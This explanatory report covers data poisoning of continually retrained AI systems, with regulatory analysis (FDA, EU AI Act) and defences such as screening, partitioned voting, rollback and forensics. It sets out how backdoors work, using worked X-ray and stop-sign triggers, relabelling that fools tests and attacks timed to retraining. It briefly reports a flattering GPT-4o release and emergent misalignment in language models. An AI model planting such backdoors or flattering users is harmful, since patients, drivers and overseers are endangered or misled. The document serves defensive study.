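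Many products could use such plans. FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year, according to a vendor's press release, PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026). Those figures include devices without a plan.

### Automatic and local changes

The manufacturer should state in its plan whether each change will be manual or automatic. FDA calls a change manual if a person has to act, review or decide at any point, and automatic if software does everything. It also calls automatic changes "continuous learning", but these can include batch retraining if software tests each new version and then installs it. FDA was willing to consider plans for automatic changes, but it saw them as more complex and suggested that manufacturers limit what such updates can alter.

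The plan should also state whether every device will receive the same new version (a global change) or whether versions will differ between hospitals or patients (a local change). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August version, reports both distinctions.

A local change makes poisoning easier but limits the damage. Suppose ten hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays a quarter and someone corrupts 60 X-ray records at one of them. The corrupted records make up 0.6% of the new data in a global update, which goes to all ten hospitals. They make up 6% of the new data if that hospital's model is updated locally, but only its patients are at risk. Local updates also leave the manufacturer with ten models to check each quarter instead of one.

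### What FDA asks about the data

Most of the protection against poisoning comes from the data management part of the protocol. In an appendix to the December 2024 version, FDA listed questions for manufacturers to consider, including how many sites will supply data, how to promote the data's authenticity and integrity, and how to trace a problem to its cause. A manufacturer would struggle to answer the last question without a provenance record, which is a protected record of where each item came from, when it arrived and what anyone did to it.

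FDA asks for even more detail about labels. It calls the method of establishing a patient's true condition the reference standard. If doctors provide it, the manufacturer should explain how many take part, what their qualifications are and how they settle disagreements. It should also say whether any of the labelling is automatic and whether training and test data are labelled differently. FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the model's errors or tend to coincide with them. When both make the same error, testing doesn't reveal it, as when a sticker fools both a car and its labelling software.

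FDA's rule on test data is stricter than common practice. Developers must not use the test data to build the model, and the data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. A carmaker that tests its sign reader on recordings from the fleet that supplied its training data would fall short. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the August version also calls for multi-site test data that the manufacturer keeps out of development.

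In the December 2024 version, FDA asked directly about poisoning, though without using the word. It asked what controls prevent and detect unauthorised access to the datasets or manipulation of them, and gave the example of "malicious addition or deletion of data" to affect a model's performance. The question draws attention to the manufacturer's own datasets, so a company could answer it by describing its passwords and access logs, without considering records that someone corrupted before they left the hospital. For the security of updates, FDA referred manufacturers to its general cybersecurity guidance, which is mainly about protecting devices, their connections and their software from intruders.

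FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is more explicit. It covers the whole life of an AI device and lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats that manufacturers should consider. The guidance doesn't appear to be final yet. FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, meaning it would publish it if resources allowed. Chen (2026), a consultant, still treated it as a draft in May, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

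### One hospital's records

For example, a program might flag chest X-rays likely to show a collapsed lung, so that radiologists read them first. The manufacturer retrains it every quarter on 1,000 X-rays from each of ten hospitals, and about 100 of each hospital's X-rays show a collapsed lung. The original version detected 92% of collapsed lungs in testing. Under the plan, a new version must detect at least 87%.

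One hospital has just bought a portable X-ray machine that prints a small stamp in the corner of each image. In its first quarter, the machine takes 60 of the hospital's 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs. An intruder with a stolen password changes the records of all 60 to "normal", and the hospital sends them to the manufacturer with the rest. Suppose the stamp becomes the trigger of a backdoor, so that the retrained model detects only 20% of collapsed lungs in X-rays with the stamp but still detects 92% in those without it.

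The manufacturer could have noticed the attack before training by comparing the hospital's records with those from earlier quarters. The share of X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung fell from 10% to 4%, and chance alone would rarely change it by more than about 2 percentage points. But across all ten hospitals the share fell only from 10% to 9.4%, which is easy to dismiss. An attacker who changed ten records a quarter would be hard to spot even in the single hospital's figures.

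Independent labelling would be a stronger check. If radiologists working for the manufacturer reread all 10,000 X-rays, they would correct most of the false labels, but this would be expensive. A random 5% sample would contain an average of three altered X-rays. Three obvious collapsed lungs labelled "normal", all from the same machine, should be enough to start an investigation.

If the manufacturer misses these signs, its performance evaluation may or may not reveal the poisoning. The table shows how the poisoned model would perform on four test sets, each with 500 X-rays that actually show collapsed lungs.

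| Source of the test X-rays | Labels | Collapsed lungs detected | Passes at 87%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals, none with the new machine | Correct | 460 of 500 (92%) | Yes |
| All ten hospitals in equal numbers | Correct | 438 of 500 (88%) | Yes, narrowly |
| The affected hospital | Correct | 244 of 500 (49%) | No |
| The affected hospital | Altered by the intruder | 184 of 200 (92%) | Yes |

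With altered labels, the test makes the poisoned model look better than its predecessor. The intruder has relabelled 300 of the 500 collapsed lungs as normal, so missing them no longer counts as an error. The old model correctly flags 276 of them, but these now count as false alarms. The poisoned model flags only 60, so it seems to have eliminated 216 false alarms without missing any more collapsed lungs. In one of FDA's examples, the maker of a patient monitor plans the same kind of improvement, with fewer false alarms and detection kept within an agreed margin, and it can release the new version without another application.

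Testing on data from other sites, as FDA prefers, would prevent this mistake and expose corruption that made the model worse everywhere. But it wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because no X-ray from the other hospitals has the stamp. The best test here uses X-rays from the affected hospital, labelled by someone else. A manufacturer should therefore test on data from outside hospitals and also on a held-out, independently labelled sample from each hospital that supplies training data.

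It should also report the results separately for each hospital and machine. In the test that uses all ten hospitals, the overall figure is 88%, but the figure at the affected hospital is only 49%. FDA asked manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate and mentioned differences in how a site acquires its images, so a careful answer would include the new machine.

After release, radiologists still read every X-ray, but they read the unflagged ones later, and a patient's condition may worsen in the meantime. FDA asked how manufacturers would track diagnostic errors that don't qualify as adverse events, detect changes in particular groups of patients and decide when to return to an earlier version. But if the manufacturer checks the program against the hospital's records while the intruder is still altering them, many of the collapsed lungs the program missed will look like correct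 answers. Returning to the earlier version might help only until the next quarterly update, unless the manufacturer also corrects or deletes the 60 records.

### Poisoning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the maker must show in a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. The Act applies to medical devices alongside the existing device laws, according to Council of the EU documents on the 2026 amendments.

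Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate their training data, which it calls data poisoning. This is broader than a requirement to secure the database, because a company must also be able to respond when prevention fails. For the X-ray program, that could mean finding the 60 records and retraining without them.

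The article is less clear about who counts as an attacker. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The intruder with the stolen password fits, but a hospital clerk who is allowed to edit records and does so maliciously may not. The words on data poisoning don't mention authorisation, so they are probably better read as covering the clerk too.

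Article 15 also requires the maker to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system that continues to learn after sale produces biased outputs that affect its later inputs. The X-ray program could create such a loop without an attacker. If radiologists look harder at the X-rays it flags, they will find more small collapsed lungs in those X-rays than in the rest, and the next version, trained on their reports, will learn to flag the same kinds of X-ray. An attacker can also exploit a feedback loop, as in the experiments on the water plant's detector.

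Articles 15 and 43 don't apply directly to cars. The Act puts EU vehicle law in a separate list of product laws. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, only a few other articles apply to high-risk systems covered by that list. The maker of the car that misreads marked stop signs would therefore have no duty under Article 15 to prevent data poisoning.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

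Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if it undergoes a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after sale that the maker did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under the same article, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

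A model retrained every quarter at the manufacturer's premises may not "continue to learn" in this sense. That may matter little in practice, because the general definition already excludes planned changes.

It is harder to decide whether a poisoned version is a planned change. On one reading it is, because the maker of the X-ray program planned to retrain it on hospital records and did so, and the new version needs no further assessment. But Article 43(4) refers to changes in a system's performance as well as in the system itself, and the maker didn't plan for the program to miss 80% of collapsed lungs in stamped X-rays. On this second reading, the poisoned version falls outside the exception. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but nobody could apply it until someone discovered the backdoor, so until then the maker would release the model under either reading.

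FDA recommends a detailed protocol, which a manufacturer can later use to show whether a particular update followed the plan. The AI Act is less specific about what a plan should contain, but its duty to deal with poisoning will be binding and applies whether or not the manufacturer has a plan.

That duty doesn't apply yet. The 2026 amendments took effect on July 27 and postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. The European Commission can also limit the Act's application where a product law already has equivalent requirements for AI, so the detailed rules for medical devices may change again before 2028.

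Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems already on the market when the Act's requirements begin to apply become subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. If quarterly retraining doesn't count as such a change, a program first sold in 2027 could go on learning from hospital records for years without being subject to Article 15.

### Does advance approval make poisoning easier?

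A separate review of each version would probably miss a backdoor. This is the best argument for approving changes in advance, and it also supports the Dutch proposal to audit carmakers instead of re-approving their updates. For the poisoned X-ray program, FDA's reviewers would have received the same test result, 92%, and had no particular reason to doubt it. Reviewing a plan at least lets them ask where the data will come from and who will label it. The manufacturer also has to choose its pass mark before it sees the results, so it can't lower the mark to suit a disappointing model.

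A plan can speed up repairs too. Once the maker of the X-ray program had removed the false records, it could retrain and release a clean version under the plan, as long as it followed the protocol. Without a plan, it might have to wait for FDA to authorise the replacement.

US law also makes it harder for a poisoned version to become a benchmark for other products. Many companies bring a device to the American market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to FDA, the comparison must use the version of the existing device that the agency reviewed. A version that its manufacturer later changed under the plan can serve as the benchmark only after FDA has cleared it in a further submission.

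The case against advance approval is that the regulator gives up its chance to stop a particular release. When a manufacturer later submits a new application, FDA doesn't intend to re-examine whether earlier changes made under the plan were adequate. A poisoned version that passes its tests may therefore never receive outside review. A plan that FDA approved when ten well-run hospitals supplied the data will stay in force even if one of them later neglects its security.

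A plan can also help an attacker choose when to act. FDA recommended that manufacturers publish a summary of their planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements, excluding trade secrets. Doctors have good reason to want this information, but an attacker could also use it to learn how much a model's accuracy may fall before the manufacturer withholds an update. Fixed retraining dates would also help the attacker, as Wikipedia's predictable snapshots do. Some manufacturers may instead retrain when they notice a change in the incoming data, which FDA lists as an example of a reason to retrain. An attacker could then trigger retraining by changing the data.

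A manufacturer can do all this without keeping the whole plan secret. It can publish its pass mark and still choose at random which X-rays its radiologists will reread, so an attacker can't know which false labels will escape the check.

On balance, the objections are reasons to demand better plans rather than to return to separate reviews. The most useful addition would be a rule for when not to retrain. The manufacturer of the X-ray program could promise in its protocol to leave out a hospital's data whenever the share of collapsed lungs there changed by more than 3 percentage points, until someone had explained the change. Chance would seldom cause a change that large, and the rule would have kept the altered records out of training because the share fell from 10% to 4%. If the manufacturer trained on them anyway, FDA's advance approval would not cover the new version.

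## Screening and quarantining field data before training

The X-ray manufacturer's rule for leaving out a hospital's data is a simple ingestion gate, a check that field data must pass before a developer may train on it. A more thorough gate for road-sign recordings could have nine steps. The first five control what enters the training store, and the other four limit the damage if poisoned data gets through.

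| Step | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate the source | Recordings from imaginary cars, or ones that someone altered on the way | A real car filming a staged scene |
| 2. Record provenance | Nothing by itself, but later steps depend on it | False details from a hacked car |
| 3. Hold | Attacks that someone notices during the hold | Squares that nobody reports |
| 4. Check | Wrong labels, harmful samples, floods of data from one source | Correctly labelled signs with squares |
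| 5. Admit by trust level | Large amounts of unreviewed data from strangers | An attacker inside a trusted source |
| 6. Train a trial model | Poison that visibly disturbs training | Poison that takes effect only alongside older data, if the trial leaves that data out |
| 7. Compare it with the current model | A loss of accuracy, overall or in one group | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the tests |
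| 8. Release in stages | Faults that appear in ordinary driving | A backdoor that nobody triggers during the trial |
| 9. Keep a version to return to | Further harm once someone finds the fault | Poison that is still in the training store |

### Sources and limits

A car can sign each recording with a secret key stored in its electronics. The manufacturer can then verify which car sent it and that nobody has changed it since. This prevents tampering in transit, which *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* lists as a poisoning route, and it stops one person from posing as thousands of cars.

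However, a signature doesn't prove that nobody staged the scene. A car that films a planted yellow square still signs an accurate recording. Messages between cars have the same weakness. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on cars that share traffic information. In one sequence, a car reacted to a falsified message and then sent a message describing its new movement. That second message influenced another car. A check for tampering would have passed it, because nobody had tampered with it.

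The provenance record should include the car, the place, the arrival time and who or what labelled the recording. The manufacturer can then limit how much it accepts from each source.

Such limits would also make the attack that used votes about wags harder. If the provider used at most five votes per account per training round, the attacker would need 40 accounts to cast the same 200 votes. Hillel and colleagues call for stronger defences against malicious feedback that follows the service's rules, and a limit on votes per account is an obvious candidate.

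A limit on votes per account helps less when an attack needs less poison. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor required about 5% of the preference data, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also reports attacks that needed as little as 1%. In a round of 100,000 votes with five per account, an attacker would need 1,000 accounts to reach 5% and 200 to reach 1%. A group that can hijack accounts in bulk, as the webmail spammers did, could get either number. A provider could also give votes from new accounts less weight.

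Limiting the number of recordings per car does little against stickers on signs, because hundreds of uncompromised cars may film the same sign. The manufacturer should also limit the number of recordings per sign. With a limit of five, 20 signs with stickers could add at most 100 recordings to the training store, however many cars passed them.

The manufacturer can also apply stricter checks to sources it trusts less. Pictures from its own test track might go straight into the store, while pictures from customers' cars would need automatic checks, and a person would review any unexplained markings. These differences give an attacker a reason to target the most trusted source. The intruder in the X-ray example used a hospital's own records, which most such schemes would trust.

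### Time in quarantine

Quarantine means keeping field data separate from the training data for a fixed period or until someone clears it. A 60-day hold gives drivers and road crews time to report altered signs, and lets the manufacturer compare each sign with older and newer recordings. It also makes a brief attack timed to a collection date less likely to succeed. The hold is useful only if someone examines the recordings during that time.

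Holding data delays safety fixes. Suppose the current model misreads a new type of roadworks sign, causing one crash a month across the fleet. A 60-day hold would then mean about two more crashes. The manufacturer could let urgent recordings skip the hold once a person has inspected them, but an attacker who can make cars brake hard near a sticker might get recordings of the sticker treated as urgent.

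Privacy limits how long a manufacturer can quarantine recordings. They may show faces, number plates and where a car has been, and EU data protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. A manufacturer would struggle to justify keeping everything for years in case an attack comes to light. It could blur faces and plates on arrival and replace each car's identity with a code, which would still let it count recordings per car. In federated learning, the developer never receives the raw examples, so it can't quarantine them. It can only limit the size of each device's update to the model and test the combined model.

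### Testing what a sample does

Nelson and colleagues, who poisoned a spam filter with emails containing a whole dictionary, also tested a way to keep such emails out. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each new email affects the filter's accuracy.

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing pool for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
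3. Compare the two filters' mistakes on the 50 test emails.
4. Do this five times with different random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new email if it makes the filter significantly worse.

Each dictionary email made the filter misjudge an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate test emails. Each ordinary spam message added an average of at most 4.4 such errors. A threshold between these values caught all the dictionary emails without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

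RONI failed against the narrower attack, in which a contractor hides rivals' bids. The attack emails affect only a particular future message, and the test set contains nothing like it. The images with yellow squares would pass RONI for a similar reason. Adding a correctly labelled speed-limit sign with a square on it wouldn't make the model worse at recognising ordinary signs, and might make it slightly better. To catch the attack, RONI would need stop signs with squares in its test set, but a manufacturer that thought to include them would already know what to look for.

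The method also requires ten training runs per email, which is trivial for a program that counts words but impractical for a large neural network and 100,000 new images. A developer could test data in groups, such as everything from one hospital, but a few bad samples might then have too little effect to notice.

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned emails in and adjusting the scores at which the filter labels a message as spam. The filter stopped labeling legitimate email as spam, but it labeled almost all actual spam as "unsure".

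### Outliers and clusters

An outlier filter discards samples that differ too much from others with the same label. For images, a developer can compare the numbers a trained network computes just before its answer, which tend to be similar for similar pictures. A stop sign mislabelled as a speed limit will usually stand out from real speed-limit signs. A clustering filter divides the pictures under each label into groups and looks for a small, separate group, which might consist of mislabelled stop signs.

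Clean-label poison passes screening because its labels are correct and its examples resemble others in the same class. A speed-limit sign with a square on it still looks like a speed-limit sign. The marked signs might form a separate group, but so might signs covered in snow or graffiti, and a reviewer would find correct labels in all of these groups. A stricter filter would discard more of the rare cases that safety engineers want.

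Most such filters also assume that only a small fraction of the data is poisoned. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) argue that this is reasonable for a large archive but not for a single batch. They trained an image classifier on six batches in turn, each containing different classes of object, and kept no images from earlier batches. In one batch, they applied a standard distortion, such as blur, to every image and left the labels unchanged. With one common training method, this reduced the classifier's final accuracy on all classes from 48.8% to 39.1%.

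A developer who tested the classifier on images held back from the same batch would have seen reasonable accuracy, because those images had the same distortion. The attacks also damaged what the classifier had learned from other batches. When Pawlak and colleagues trained on all the batches together, the harm was almost entirely confined to the distorted classes. This favors full retraining, at least against this kind of poison.

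A developer can screen text samples by having a language model read them. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes using a language model to predict whether a dataset will make a model broadly misaligned, and to flag the rows that would contribute. Anthropic screens training data as one of several defences. However, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

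### Partitioned training with voting

A developer can also limit the damage from poisoned samples that get through screening. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into partitions, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each sample goes into exactly one partition, so adding a poisoned sample can change at most one vote.

Suppose 250 models vote on a picture of a stop sign. "Stop" gets 180 votes, "speed limit" gets 40, and the other 30 go elsewhere. The attacker's best use of a poisoned sample is to switch one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 140 by two. After 69 switches "stop" still leads by 111 to 109, and a seventieth would produce a tie. The developer can therefore certify this answer against at least 69 poisoned samples, whatever they contain. In general, if the leading answer has n₁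 votes and the runner-up n₂, the certified number is

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong in a different partition.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The certificate holds even if the poison has correct labels or looks ordinary, because the proof depends only on how many models the poison can reach.

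Partitioning the training data lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little of it. Levine and Feizi tested the method on German traffic signs, with 39,209 training images of 43 types of sign. With 50 partitions, the vote was right 89.2% of the time, and they could certify at least half of the test images against 20 added or removed training images. With 100 partitions, accuracy fell to 55.9%, and they could certify at least half of the test images against only 4 such changes. Each model then had only about nine images per type of sign, and the models disagreed too much to produce large majorities. A fleet collects far more images, so a manufacturer could probably use more partitions without losing as much accuracy.

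The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and take labels only from its own partition. With 400 partitions, Levine and Feizi reached 95.8% accuracy and certified at least half of the test images against 176 changed labels. This method would suit a hospital worried about false diagnoses in its records, but not a carmaker worried about stickers, because stickers change the images.

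*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later obtained stronger guarantees by using each sample to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this method and the one it improves on are both close to the best possible, if the paper's conjecture is true.

### Counting cars or towns

A bound of 69 images is of little use against a hacked car that can send thousands. Levine and Feizi require only that a sample's partition depend on the sample and not on the rest of the data. A manufacturer could therefore choose the partition from the car's authenticated identity, so everything from one car goes to the same model. A hacked car could then change only one vote, however many images it sent, and the result of 180 to 40 would hold against at least 69 hacked cars. Levine and Feizi don't discuss vehicles,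 but their proof carries over. The guarantee would fail if one car could pose as many, so this method depends on the signatures in the first step.

Partitioning by car doesn't help against yellow squares. If 500 cars pass a marked sign every day, recordings of it will probably reach all 250 partitions. The manufacturer could partition by town instead. Twenty marked signs in one town would then affect one vote, and an attacker would have to mark signs in at least 70 towns to overturn the result. But a hacked car that reported false locations could get its data into many partitions, so the manufacturer has to decide which attacker is the greater threat.

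Running 250 models on every camera frame might be too slow for a car. The manufacturer could instead run the vote on its own computers and investigate any picture where the voting models disagree with the new driving model. The certificate wouldn't then cover the model in the car.

Another option is to partition the data by time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, train a new model on each month's data and let the most recent models vote. The damage an attack can do then depends on how long it has been going on, not on how many samples are poisoned. Suppose the last 24 monthly models vote in November. Squares that went up in March can have affected only the eight models trained on data from March to October. If the other 16 all recognise a marked stop sign, they outvote those eight. By the following March, the attacker could have affected 12 of the 24,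 enough for a tie.

Wang and Feizi tested this on news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 voting models, they could certify a sizable share of the answers against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier. The method assumes that attackers can't falsify arrival dates. It also counts the votes of older models, which matters more for news than for road signs because news changes much faster. A model trained on the latest month of headlines recognised 59% of world news stories, but one trained on the latest 12 months recognised only 26%, because the news had changed.

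### Trial models, staged release and rollback

A developer can test new data before it affects customers by training one trial model with the new batch and one without. The developer then compares the two on independently labelled tests, with separate results for each town or hospital. Both models should also train on the older data, because clean examples can strengthen a backdoor.

Behavioural tests may give a late warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports on language models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect data. Misaligned behaviour emerged only once the incorrect share reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%. But a pattern of internal activity linked to that behaviour was already present at 5%, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. A developer could check a trial model for such patterns, though only for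 kinds of misbehaviour that researchers have already linked to a pattern.

Companies such as Waymo and Cursor have published more about testing and release than about screening field data for attacks. Staged release works well for faults that most users will encounter and dislike. It didn't stop OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, because the first users seemed to like it. It also doesn't stop a patient attacker, who can wait until every car has the new model before triggering the poisoned behavior by putting a square on a stop sign.

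The developer also needs an earlier version of the model that is ready to install, with its test results and a list of its training data. Reinstalling it removes the poisoned parameters but leaves the poisoned recordings in the data store, so the developer should stop retraining until someone has found them.

### Rollback in continual learning

Some continual learning systems check the model after every batch. Pawlak and colleagues save the model, train it on the new batch and measure how much its internal activity has changed from layer to layer. If the change grows faster than it did for a batch known to be clean, they restore the saved model and skip the new batch.

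In a test where 8% of the batches were poisoned, the method caught 80% of the attacks that distorted every class and 60% of those that distorted only half the classes. It classified 92.3% of all batches correctly in the first case and 86.2% in the second, but a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. These figures imply that, for every 100 batches, the method would catch about six of the eight poisoned ones and wrongly discard about six clean ones when every class was distorted. When only half the classes were distorted, it would catch about five and wrongly discard about 11 clean ones.

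Hu and Duan look for a sudden jump across the last two updates. Either batch could have caused it, so their method discards both and restores the model from before them. They split a set of images into 100 batches and poisoned 10 at random. The method found all 10, although the model's accuracy had looked stable. A developer can't rely on the method against frequent attacks, because poison that keeps shifting the data is statistically indistinguishable from real change.

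Both studies used attacks that make a model worse in general. A backdoor might alter the parameters much less, so these detection rates may be too optimistic for the yellow squares.

### What remains in online learning

In online learning, the developer has no trial model to examine and no release to postpone.

| Task | Batch retraining | Online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the data | Weeks or months | Seconds or minutes |
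| Check the data | Automatic checks and human review | Fast automatic checks |
| Test the new version | Before release | While people are using it |
| Limit the damage | Staged release | Small updates |
| Detect slow drift | Comparison with earlier releases | Comparison with a frozen reference model |
| Undo the damage | Reinstall an earlier version | Return automatically to a snapshot |

Limiting the size of updates can give a mathematical guarantee, at least for simple models. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts each poisoned example to its current state. One of their learners is a linear classifier, whose parameters form a list of numbers θ. After each example z that it doesn't yet classify confidently, it makes the update

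new θ = (1 − ση) × θ + η × z.

Here η is the learning rate, and σ controls how strongly each update pulls the parameters back towards zero. No example may have a length greater than 1. If the length of θ is at most 1/σ before an update, afterwards it is at most (1 − ση)/σ + η, which equals 1/σ. The attacker can't push the parameters beyond this limit, however long the attack lasts. A larger σ gives a tighter limit but restricts what the model can learn from honest data.

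Bose and colleagues use this limit to calculate the most damage an attacker could do on average while supplying 1% to 5% of the examples. Three kinds of attack on image classifiers did less damage than the calculated maximum. The researchers also applied the method to a simple model that scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are, but they have not extended it to deep neural networks, so it doesn't yet cover the models in most current products.

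Small updates can still add up, so the developer needs a fixed reference. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) proposes recording how a released model responds to harmful requests, for instance by refusing them. During later fine-tuning, the defence measures how each proposed update would change the model's behaviour relative to the released version rather than the previous training step. An online learner could use the same comparison. The reference must be sound from the start, and it will gradually go out of date. Whenever the developer replaces it with a newer model, any poison in that model becomes part of the reference.

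Automatic rollback can undo an attack within minutes if monitoring detects it. But an attacker who learns what triggers a rollback could do so repeatedly, discarding legitimate updates each time. A developer should therefore limit how many times the system can roll back before a person has to investigate.

A short delay before training on new data may be the surest protection for an online learner. If ByteDance held new clicks for a few hours, trained a separate copy of its recommender on them and tested that copy before deploying it, it would be doing fast batch retraining, as Cursor does. The delay might make recommendations for breaking news worse, but few other products need to learn from their users within minutes.

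## Tracing when and how poisoned samples entered

After the crash in January, an investigator knows that the model mistook a stop sign with a yellow square for a speed-limit sign. The manufacturer will want to know which training images caused this error, how and when they entered the training store, who was responsible and whether that person meant harm. The investigator can identify suspicious images by examining the model, but needs the manufacturer's records to find out where they came from.

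### Records

The most useful records are a snapshot of the training store after each intake, a provenance record for every item, and a log that links each released model to the snapshot, code and settings that produced it. A snapshot can be a list of hashes, one for each image and label, provided the store keeps the items themselves. The investigator can compare the lists from April and September to find anything added, deleted or changed in between.

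This comparison helps distinguish outsiders from insiders. If an image with a square has had the same hash since intake, nobody added the square inside the training store. If a label has changed, the investigator should look at who had access. Comparing snapshots taken after filtering and just before training would also expose a break-in between the two, a risk that Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) raise in *Poison Forensics*.

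The manufacturer keeps these records itself, so an employee who relabels images might also alter the list of hashes. To guard against this, the manufacturer can compute one hash of each week's list and deposit it with an outside organisation, so that any later change to the list can be detected. This doesn't help if the information was false on arrival, for instance if a hacked car reported the wrong location. Shan and colleagues consider trustworthy provenance records essential for assigning blame, and call the study of provenance in this context an open problem.

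The investigation may be simple if the records are good. The crash recording shows a yellow square, so the data team can search its archive for other signs with squares and look up where they came from. The team needs more elaborate methods when nobody recognises the trigger.

### Ruling out innocent data

Shan and colleagues' method starts from a single misclassification that the investigator already knows about. It also needs the model and all its training data. The procedure in *Poison Forensics* has five steps:

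1. For each training sample, estimate how the model's parameters would change if it forgot that sample.
2. Divide the samples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training it to give every possible answer equal probability on those samples and to answer correctly on the rest.
4. Check the original mistake. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the forgotten cluster is innocent and can be set aside.
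5. Divide the remaining samples again, and continue until no cluster can be ruled out.

Training on innocent images of stop signs makes the model less likely to give the wrong answer, so forgetting them makes it more confident in that answer. In one test, which also used a yellow square as the trigger, the researchers measured how far the model was from giving the attacker's answer. This figure started at 0.09, fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent cluster, and rose to 6.91 when it forgot the poisoned one.

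Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the samples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned samples. Some of these attacks were clean-label, and one used photographs of people wearing real glasses as the trigger. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

The method can also help distinguish poisoning from evasion and ordinary mistakes. With evasion or an ordinary mistake, making the model forget either cluster usually affects the wrong answer, so the investigator can't rule out either one. Shan and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of evasion attack and on natural errors, and it classified none of them as poisoning.

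These results may not hold when poisoned samples are rare. In the yellow-square test, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned, and the reported precision implies that the method wrongly flagged about 25 of the other 45,000. At the same rate, a search through 10 million road-sign images would flag more than 5,000 clean images along with the 200 poisoned ones.

In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a programming assistant fine-tuned on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, only 20 poisoned ones. The method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. Their alternative, CodeTracer, starts from malicious code that the assistant wrote. A language model describes what is unsafe about the code, a search finds the 500 most similar training files, and the language model judges whether each one does the same unsafe thing. CodeTracer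 missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and cost about $0.33 per incident.

However, in one test CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. The paper rounds the false positive rate to 0.00, but about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. That is acceptable if a person reviews all 60 files, but not if the company automatically bans everyone who supplied one. CodeTracer also relies on the poisoned files containing the behaviour the model learns from them. In the clean-label road-sign attack, no training image shows a mislabelled stop sign, so the investigator would have to search for the square instead.

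### Influence functions and gradient tracing

Investigators can also estimate how the model would have turned out without a particular training sample. Retraining once for every sample would take far too long, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use an approximation. The influence of a training sample z on a test example is

−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

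L is the loss, which measures the model's error on an example. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how the loss would change with each parameter. H is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it captures how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in the parameters. With n training samples, removing z changes the test loss by roughly −1/n times z's influence.

Crash investigators would use the marked stop sign, paired with the wrong label "speed limit", as the test example. A large negative influence would mean that training on z made this wrong answer more likely.

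The formula assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest possible average loss, and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. But neural networks usually violate these assumptions, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains. Developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum, and the loss can curve downwards in some directions.

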